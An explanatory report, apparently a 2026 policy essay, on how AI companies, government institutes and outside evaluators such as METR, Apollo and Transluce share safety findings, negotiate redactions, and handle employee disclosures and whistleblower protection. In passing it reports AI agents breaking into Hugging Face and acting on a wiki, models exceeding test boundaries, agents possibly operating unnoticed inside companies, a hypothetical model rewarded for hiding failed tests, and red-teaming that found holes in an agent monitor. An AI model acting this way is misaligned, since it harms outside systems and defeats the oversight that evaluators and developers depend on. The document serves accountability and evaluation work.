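Government AI institutes get some of their information from companies and the rest by testing models themselves. A developer may let an institute test a model before release, or brief officials on a new capability or early results from its own tests. Anthropic and OpenAI have also privately told the US government about weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

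The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of legal powers to access models as another gap in British regulation. An institute without such powers has to worry about upsetting the companies, which affects what it can tell others.

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes two questions to ask before the British and American institutes pass something to their counterparts in other countries. Might it contain a company's secrets? And if it leaked, could it help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security? The answers put each kind of information into one of three groups:

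| Default | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share | Standards for testing and managing risk; testing software; definitions of an incident |
| Decide case by case | Test results once a model is on sale; detailed test methods; forecasts of future capabilities |
| Withhold from the network, but perhaps tell a trusted ally | Test results before release; access to unreleased models; detailed reports of break-ins at AI companies |

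A test result can move from the most restricted group to the middle one when the company releases the model, because competitors can then try the model themselves. The British and American institutes followed roughly this pattern in 2024, when they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet together before its release and published a joint report the following month.

Companies hesitate to share partly because they fear leaks to rivals or foreign governments. They may also fear what their own government would do with a finding, especially after the Claude Fable 5 shutdown.

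Thurnherr's scheme also counts a company's displeasure as a reason not to share, which is a weakness because an institute could withhold a harmless but unflattering result just to keep its access. Thurnherr recognizes that this may matter less if institutes gain the power to demand information. That is a good reason to give them this power, even if they rarely use it.

Governments also keep secrets from outsiders for their own reasons. In September 2026, the White House had an unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models, which it had previewed mainly to large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups on both left and right wanted the framework published, and that developers of open models had largely been left out. It is much harder to see how keeping the rules secret protects the public than how keeping a particular jailbreak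 secret can.

### A proposal to include outside experts

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system in which governments, developers and independent experts would each receive different information. Its ten authors came from universities, research institutes and Google DeepMind.

Only governments would learn how companies build their models, including their training data, computing power and upcoming training runs. All three groups would learn about risks and safeguards, including test results, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses. For example, a report on a cyberattack could describe what the model did without revealing how the developer had trained it. The paper calls this approach differential disclosure, and it resembles the Forum's later reporting tiers for biological tests.

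These kinds of information overlap. For example, Kolt and colleagues note that techniques for making a model behave as intended are a safeguard but also make the model more capable. A company could exploit this overlap by labeling an awkward safety finding as a trade secret. Kolt and colleagues don't define the categories precisely, but they list what each group would receive for cybersecurity and biology.

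To discourage free riding, developers would receive information only if they contributed some. They could pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they met their commitments. Reports to other developers and experts could omit the company's name to protect its reputation, although readers might recognize it from its tests. Governments would normally see the name.

By late 2026, companies and governments had adopted parts of this design, though not necessarily because of the paper:

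| Proposal | What exists |
|---|---|
| Developers tell each other about risks and safeguards | Six do so through the Forum |
| Only contributors receive information | The Forum restricts sharing to members, but has published no minimum contribution |
| Governments receive incident reports | The EU and California require them for some incidents |
| Companies that report get legal protection | GovAI was still recommending a trial in September 2026 |
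| Independent experts receive the same safety information as developers | No general arrangement |

The missing piece would do the most to let outsiders check what companies and governments tell each other, but it is also the piece companies have the least commercial reason to build.

### Outsiders give more than they receive

Nonprofits and independent researchers already supply many of the findings. The Nightingale Collective uncovered the wiki episode, FAR.AI reports jailbreaks to developers, and independent researchers submit findings to bounty programs. But none of them can join the Forum's exchange, whose members are all developers. A researcher may spend weeks rediscovering a jailbreak that six companies have known about for months, and has no easy way to learn whether it affects other models.

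The Frontier Model Forum already has a mandate to build a channel connecting industry, civil society and government, so it could include outsiders without a new purpose. Its February 2026 plans mention governments and other "relevant stakeholders" but put other AI companies first. That order makes sense for fixing models quickly, since outside researchers can't patch Claude or Gemini, but less sense for checking whether the fixes work, because outside testers have no product to defend.

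Security is the best reason for caution, because a small nonprofit may not be able to protect a collection of working jailbreaks as well as Microsoft can. Kolt and colleagues would therefore require experts to have very good information security as well as relevant expertise. Few independent researchers could meet that standard alone, but some evaluators probably could. The Forum could let others examine sensitive material on its computers instead of sending them copies.

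Most outsiders don't need the whole collection. Someone who reports a jailbreak mainly needs to know whether the companies already know about it, whose models it affects and whether they have fixed it. The Forum could answer those questions without revealing anyone else's prompts. It would have to limit how many questions each person could ask, and delay some answers until a fix was ready, because an attacker could otherwise use the service to learn which jailbreaks still work.

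Kolt and colleagues' rule that contributors should receive information also supports sharing with evaluators. They wrote the rule for developers, but an evaluator that has reported 20 jailbreaks has contributed more than a company that signed the Forum's agreement and shared nothing.

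## What outside evaluators may publish

An evaluator can sign a contract with a developer to see unreleased models, training records or internal documents that it could not get any other way. In return, the evaluator accepts limits on what it may tell anyone else. The developer gets an assessment that people are more likely to believe than its own, but the public benefits much less if the evaluator can't reveal enough for others to judge that assessment.

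### Approval, notice and silent exits

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explained that the company reviewed and approved its outside testers' publications to protect confidential information and check facts. It also printed contract excerpts that defined confidential information to include unreleased models and their outputs, the tester's own work product, and the terms of the contract. A tester who found an unreleased model lying would have needed OpenAI's written permission to publish the finding, and permission to disclose the contract's restrictions. Under one excerpt, confidentiality ended after two years, except for trade secrets.

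Similar terms still applied in June 2026, when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) warned readers at the top that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post.

METR had already negotiated more freedom for a study of four companies that spring. The companies had no right to approve the report and saw a draft only a week before publication. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation very hard to stop.

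However, each company decided what non-public information about itself METR could include, and could silently leave the study at any point before giving that approval. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew when its results looked bad. METR also mentioned redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions.

METR depends on good relations with developers. It acknowledged, with unusual frankness, that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between developers.

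### Promises of employee-like access

Outsiders used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, thinks this is too late. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it argued that such tests could not have caught the behavior behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst accidents could happen while only the developer's staff are using a model, when the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors it.

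After the break-in, Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators and give them access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on September 12, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Neither promise specified what an employee's access means, though access varies widely by role. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggested giving evaluators the same access as staff who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. It also recommended that evaluators stay continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The evaluator Apollo Research, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers ignored their findings.

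### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models as they work. Transluce had published its own terms three days earlier in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo described its agreement in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

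| Evaluator | Subject | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by earning rewards | A first assessment, with a second, on monitoring, agreed only in preliminary form |
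| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch problems such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Unlike the others, Goodfire writes mainly for OpenAI's staff, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is not much of an independent check.

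### What evaluators can see, and where

Transluce's staff will be able to use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also review selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

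METR's scope is narrower, but METR has more freedom within it. According to OpenAI's announcement, METR would set its own priorities for examining the chosen training run, subject to the agreed access and resources. That freedom is valuable because an evaluator who can only answer the developer's questions may never discover that the developer asked the wrong ones.

Transluce's team will work at OpenAI's offices, on devices OpenAI provides. Charnock and colleagues point out that working inside a developer allows deeper access under stronger security controls. But it also makes the evaluator depend on the company it is judging for equipment and records.

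In a scathing blog post, *METR DFIR Role*, Ottenheimer (2026) complained that METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in on OpenAI's premises with data that OpenAI had assembled. On its first two visits, METR had 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. It received the full set on the third visit. The delay was a handicap because, until then, METR couldn't find anything OpenAI's search had missed. But METR's eventual access to the full set matters more than where it did the work.

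### Redactions at OpenAI

In posts that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo explained that under their agreement, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can tell readers how a redaction affects its conclusions and their ability to assess them. It calls this right "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the agreement.

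Suppose Apollo finds that one training exercise rewards a model for hiding a failed test. OpenAI can have the description of the exercise removed because its design is confidential, but it can't have the finding removed just because it looks bad. Apollo's report could then state that an exercise rewarded concealment, that OpenAI had removed the details, and that readers therefore couldn't judge how serious the problem was.

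The ban on removing unfavorable findings will be hard to enforce. Almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is confidential, so a company that dislikes a finding can usually cite confidentiality to remove the evidence for it. Apollo's right to explain that evidence is missing is the better protection. If OpenAI removes so much that a conclusion has no visible support, Apollo can say so publicly, and readers may suspect something worse than the evidence would have shown.

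Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may disclose whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Unlike Apollo, Transluce has not announced an explicit ban on redacting findings for being unfavorable.

Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because evaluators work inside a company mainly to catch problems before release. If Transluce discovered that an unreleased model deceives its testers, it could tell only OpenAI. The restriction may be temporary. Under OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts, a model stopped counting as non-public once the company released it, and a similar rule would let Transluce publish its results after a launch. But by then OpenAI would have been using the model internally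 for weeks or months, and the public would learn of the danger only after it had passed or spread.

### Time to fix problems

OpenAI also wants time to fix the problems evaluators find. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company included this among seven principles for outside assessors in September. OpenAI's November protocols cover disclosure periods.

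Delaying publication makes sense for weaknesses in monitoring. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and a researcher from another safety organization, Redwood Research, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to detect misbehaving agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. Publishing details of these vulnerabilities before OpenAI had fixed them could have helped someone get a harmful agent past the monitor.

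Delaying publication until the company fixes the problem makes less sense for a general conclusion, such as a finding that OpenAI's tests fail to detect deception. An attacker gains little from knowing this, and the company might need a year to correct it. The evaluator could publish the conclusion promptly and withhold only the details of weaknesses that still need fixing. The agreement should set an end date for any delay, as coordinated disclosure does for software flaws.

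### Conversations with employees

Even after reading thousands of transcripts, an evaluator can miss something that everyone on the developer's team knows. Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

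Apollo also can't publish information based on these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms that it is accurate (an attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently. In the example of the training exercise, an engineer might mention over lunch that colleagues had noticed the problem in August and ignored it. Apollo could look for messages or records that prove this, or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report that and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

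Requiring confirmation is reasonable because the engineer may have misunderstood or be repeating a rumor, and the company should not have to answer for every casual remark. A written attestation is also more useful to readers than an anonymous quotation, because OpenAI would be responsible if the attestation were false.

The people with the most useful information may also take the greatest risk by talking to Apollo. When Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm something, the company learns that somebody said it, and on a small team it could probably guess who. Employees may be especially wary after OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October in a dispute over sensitive information. Apollo could protect them by requesting documents on the whole subject instead of confirmation of one remark, and by asking many people the same questions.

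### Disputes, money and conflicts of interest

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises this with its contact there. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also contact the committee directly and will give it the complete, unredacted findings.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a model's release, so reporting a finding to it could change what OpenAI does even if the finding is never published. The committee is less suited to deciding what the public may read, because its members, though supposed to be independent of management, help govern the organization whose reputation is at stake. An outside arbitrator who had signed the same confidentiality agreement as the evaluator could settle disputes over redactions and would see only what the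 evaluator already knew.

Transluce and its staff are accepting no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. In 2025, OpenAI said that it offered compensation to all its outside testers, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results. Paying testers regardless of results removes the most direct incentive to please a developer, but an evaluator whose income comes from repeat contracts still has reason not to offend its customers. Donations make it easier to say no to a developer. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Donations don't solve the problem completely, though, because even a rich evaluator needs the developer's permission for access.

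Accepting free computing can also raise concerns. Ottenheimer objected that METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in using about $400,000 in credits donated by OpenAI, and spent them on running an OpenAI model that had taken part in the break-in. The choice of model was a bigger problem than the donated credits, because METR acknowledged in its report that its methods would not have held up if the model had been deceiving the investigators.

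OpenAI's November protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period is a required wait between conflicting jobs, such as auditing a developer and then working for it. Without one, an evaluator hoping for a job at OpenAI might write a gentler report, and one who moved to Google could take OpenAI's secrets there.

OpenAI also approves each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This is a reasonable precaution before giving outsiders access to unreleased models, but OpenAI could also use it to keep out a persistent critic. Transluce could discourage that by reporting how many people OpenAI rejected and on which of the three grounds.

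### The critics and OpenAI's replies

Many safety researchers thought OpenAI had delivered much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx founded Nightingale, the group that exposed what OpenAI's agents were doing on a German wiki. She told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organizations seemed allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx asked people to imagine being an employee who could discuss company information only with approved coworkers. Mowshowitz reports that some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

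OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A spokesperson told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right about OpenAI's promise of employee-like access. Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, even though it was about to work with OpenAI and had every reason to be polite. The absence of standards is a reason to begin cautiously, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI had promised employee-like access two months earlier.

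Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He worries that the company is retreating from that pledge. He also thinks OpenAI picked four good organizations and deserves credit for letting them in voluntarily. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027, although the details are not final, so it should be clear within a few months whether the program will continue beyond the pilots.

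OpenAI could address some of the criticism by letting outsiders read the Slack channels used by the teams under assessment, which would be enough for most purposes. The company's Slack also contains personal gossip and trade secrets unrelated to safety, which is a decent argument against letting outsiders read all of it.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warned in September that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. A company could, for example, advertise that independent experts had examined its models while its contracts barred them from saying how little they had seen. The rights Apollo and Transluce negotiated to describe the limits of their own work are a good defense against this, if journalists and officials read past the summary.

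### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had already done a similar job at Anthropic, estimating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work ran from August 12, a month before Altman's pledge, to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse requests for information and redact anything non-public.

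Anthropic gave METR internal training metrics and test scores for unreleased models. This was more than METR had expected, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only uncertainty about each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4.

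METR thought AI was responsible for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, though it called this judgment substantially uncertain. It ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Faster work may also not bring results equally fast, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for it to finish.

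The assessment also revealed a difference between two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two." Anthropic's public wording was defensible but more reassuring than its own evidence. Only someone who had seen both versions could have noticed the difference, and Anthropic let METR publish the finding.

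METR had published unfavorable findings about Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion. These cases are decent evidence that Anthropic doesn't use its redaction rights to suppress unfavorable verdicts, at least when METR would notice and could say so.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up. METR reported this reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

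Readers can still see from METR's published ranges how much the benchmark estimate depends on its assumptions, and they can compare the scores of models that are on sale. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. But they can't examine the hidden evidence and decide whether it supports a figure of two rather than 1.3. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes a second opinion more valuable. Anthropic could get one without publishing anything by showing the same material to another evaluator.

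Redacting evidence can also make news coverage sound more certain. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR had limited its claim to well-specified tasks and given a wide range around the estimate. News stories usually leave out detail anyway, but a reporter who can't see the evidence has little to report except the main number.

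The table compares the terms on which evaluators have worked.

| Arrangement | What the company could remove | What the evaluator could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 contracts | Anything it did not approve | Contract terms were confidential |
| METR's four-company study, early 2026 | Non-public information about itself | Any redactions METR considered highly relevant |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it |
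| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions affected the conclusions, and which requests OpenAI refused |

Outside evaluators have gained much more freedom in a year, mostly to describe what is missing, but developers still decide how much evidence the public sees.

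### Evaluators' own security

Developers have a strong argument for keeping that control, because an evaluator might leak their confidential information. METR works with several competing developers at once, so a thief or a careless employee could expose information from all of them.

METR restricts information even among its own staff, using six levels of confidentiality that range from public information to information limited to a single project (METR, 2026). When a developer gives METR an unreleased model, METR assigns it an animal codename, such as "playful-panda," and only the researchers testing the model can see its answers. They use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. New employees practice answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

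The policy also lists easy mistakes, such as letting a meeting title appear on the screen outside a conference room, or saying that METR doesn't have access to one model, which may reveal by elimination that it has access to another. Under the policy, staff should not bet on public prediction markets about subjects where they might have inside knowledge, and they should use only public information when commenting on developers. An evaluator's employees may therefore be less free to criticize a company than an outsider who knows much less.

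These precautions did not prevent the two incidents that METR disclosed in August, the theft of an account key and the later probing of its systems. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* that the thieves used about $600,000 worth of credits and that nobody noticed for weeks. METR wasn't paying for the credits, which may be why nobody noticed sooner. The theft revealed no secrets, but a developer would reasonably ask whether METR would have noticed a quieter intruder any sooner. Ottenheimer also criticized METR for a flaw in a public website that exposed unpublished test data until a stranger reported it.

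METR investigated both incidents with outside consultants and spent more on security afterwards. Publishing the account was awkward for an organization that asks companies to trust it, but METR could not reasonably expect developers to disclose their near misses if it hid its own. Developers could make this kind of report a condition of access, along with regular outside audits and a duty to warn every affected company at once.

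Evaluators also have to contain the models they test. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testers had found its models acting beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests, some of which deliberately use weaker safeguards. In a first scan of its own tests, METR found no evidence that an agent had hacked anyone else. An evaluator that can't contain a model could cause the kind of incident that testing is meant to prevent, so developers have good reason to check its test environment before handing over a model with its safeguards removed.

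## Talking across organizations in shared offices and joint projects

Contracts govern what an evaluator may publish, but safety researchers also learn a lot about each other's work by talking. The field is small, and people often change employers. Of the three researchers OpenAI fired in autumn 2026, Tomek Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, and Jasmine Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute. Before joining OpenAI, the three had started a paper that researchers from across the industry later joined.

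People with careers like these can get an answer from another organization in minutes, while a formal request might take weeks. They can also reveal a secret without noticing, because talking about research with a friend doesn't feel like a disclosure.

### Shared offices

Several nonprofits run offices where people from different AI safety organizations work together. Constellation, in Berkeley, has hosted staff from METR and Redwood Research as well as visitors from AI companies. FAR.AI runs another shared office in Berkeley, FAR.Labs. The London Initiative for Safe AI has housed Apollo Research and training programs for people entering the field.

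In a shared office, a researcher can show a half-finished result to someone who has already tried the same thing. Newcomers can also meet people who would probably never answer an unsolicited email. This helps address the complaint that access depends on whom you know, but only for newcomers who can get a desk.

Accidental disclosures are also more likely in a shared office. A visitor can read a whiteboard, glimpse a screen, or notice that everyone from one company has stopped coming to lunch shortly before a launch. Office staff can ask visitors to keep what they overhear to themselves and can exclude people who don't. But the staff can't know which remarks are confidential, and the office is not a party to the contract between a company and its employee.

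A researcher may therefore have to follow the office's rules, an employer's rules and the terms of a joint project at once. Visitors should ask about the office's rules when they arrive. Breaking an employer's rules has the most serious consequences. OpenAI and its former employees disagree about what the company's rules allowed.

### The OpenAI dismissals of 2026

*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR published its report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI fired both men and Wang, who had helped lead the team that makes the company's case that its models are safe.

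The *Wall Street Journal* broke the news on October 1. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures," as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A week later, the researchers published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and each gave their own account on social media.

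Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, quotes his reply: "Talking to METR was my job." He says that nobody told him what he had said wrong, or when, and that OpenAI put nothing in writing.

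Balesni says OpenAI told him on his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Besides working on the Hugging Face investigation, he had been trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that he discussed this effort with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

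Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email, a reason unrelated to outside organizations. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared among her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to remove her access.

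OpenAI disputes that the firings were related to raising safety concerns. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several clear violations of its policies on handling information. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) also reports the company's claim that its investigation uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the three had disclosed. An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included keeping its promise to host outside evaluators.

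These accounts are at least partly compatible, since OpenAI could have had several grounds for firing Korbak and told him only one. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the company's claim that the mishandling "went beyond" the three employees' work with an outside evaluator. That wording suggests the evaluator work was part of the complaint, although OpenAI did not link the firings to METR when it spoke to Forlini. METR declined to comment.

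### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly what the information was, who received it, or which policies each person broke. Nolan cites a *Bloomberg* report that some of it was about the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. In September, the news site *The Information* had published a story about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make the model harder to monitor. The three deny being the source, and say the story damaged their own efforts to get companies to limit such techniques. They also mention a rumor about a shared board-level memo, but say nobody raised it with them.

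Without these facts, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI punished ordinary safety work or a serious breach. Its silence is weak evidence either way, since employers often have legal reasons not to discuss why they fired someone. But OpenAI could publish the policies it calls clear without discussing anyone's conduct. It could also let its Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies the letter addressed, examine the evidence and report whether the company followed its procedures.

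The underlying disagreement is about whether an employee could have known the rules. OpenAI says its policies were clear. Korbak and colleagues say the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time. Both could be right if a general ban on sharing confidential information was clear but nobody had worked out how it applied to an evaluator OpenAI had invited in.

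The letter claims that the dismissals, and the way OpenAI communicated them, have made former colleagues afraid to speak. The three are not neutral witnesses, but frightened employees would be unlikely to confirm this to a reporter. People at OpenAI had dissented openly before. According to the letter, 394 of them signed a petition about slowing the development of the most advanced AI. An outside organization could survey the staff anonymously to find out whether they are still willing to dissent.

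Even if OpenAI had good reasons for the firings, employees who don't know what the three researchers did wrong may avoid all conversations with evaluators, including useful ones. The researchers therefore asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. They also feared that the company would use their dismissal to end METR's work. According to BNN Bloomberg, OpenAI replied that it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors. METR was one of the four assessors OpenAI named in its November announcement.

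### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had fired a safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 in an earlier dispute over sharing information outside the company. He worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. On a podcast that June, he said he had written a document about the safety and security measures more advanced AI would require and had sent it to three outside researchers for comments.

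Aschenbrenner said he had checked the document first and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. He said that when he asked what confidential information remained, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He didn't consider this a secret because Altman said similar things in public, and he thought it was normal at OpenAI to ask outsiders for feedback on safety ideas.

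Aschenbrenner had also annoyed OpenAI by writing a memo criticizing its security and by refusing to sign an employee letter demanding the board's resignation. He said OpenAI told him the memo was why it fired him rather than giving him a warning. Mowshowitz cautioned in *OpenAI #8* that this was only Aschenbrenner's side of the story, though OpenAI had not responded after more than a week. The company later denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

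Aschenbrenner and Balesni both say they removed sensitive details before sharing documents and acted within the norms of the time. If so, removing what you personally consider sensitive is poor protection, because the company may disagree afterwards. Having an authorized second reader approve the document would have been safer. The cases differ in that Aschenbrenner was asking for comments on his own ideas, while Korbak's job was to deal with METR. Aschenbrenner was also told which line was the problem, so other people could at least argue about whether it was confidential.

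In both cases, the dismissed employees had pressed for more caution or worked closely with people who did. Retaliation is therefore plausible but not proven, since employees who criticize their employer may also mishandle documents.

### What whistleblower law protects

Greg Casar, a US congressman, thought the 2026 firings looked like retaliation against whistleblowers. But Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, wrote on social media that California law generally protects employees who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their company. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organizations, and doubted that there should be one. Nolan concludes from what was known at the time that the three probably wouldn't qualify for protection.

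California's general whistleblower statute mainly covers suspected violations of the law, which leaves out many dangerous things AI companies can legally do. The state's 2025 frontier AI law partly fills this gap by protecting employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report their employer if they have reasonable cause to believe that it has created a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the 2025 law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

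If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their firing, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps employees who can afford to bring a case, but it doesn't prevent them from being fired.

| Who hears about the danger | Protection for an employee in California |
|---|---|
| A manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Yes, if the report concerns a danger or violation the law covers |
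| The state attorney general or a federal authority | Yes, on the same condition |
| A lawyer, in confidence, to report a suspected violation of law | Federal law gives immunity from trade-secret claims |
| An outside AI safety organization | Generally none |
| A journalist or the public | Generally none |

An employee who tells METR about a danger therefore has less protection than one who tells the attorney general, even though METR would probably understand the problem better. Bullock's doubts about extending protection are reasonable, because "safety organization" has no legal definition and a company's rival could fund such a group. A narrower law could protect confidential reports to a few approved evaluators that meet security standards.

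In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Their letter, which VentureBeat printed in *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, asked for an anonymous way to reach the company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. It also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who went public after other routes had failed. California has since required the internal channel, but not a channel to an independent organization or protection for employees who go public.

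British law, which covers people working in London, is somewhat broader. It can protect a worker who goes to the press, but only under strict conditions. Among other conditions, the worker must usually have raised the matter with the employer or a regulator first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up.

### Rules for everyday conversations

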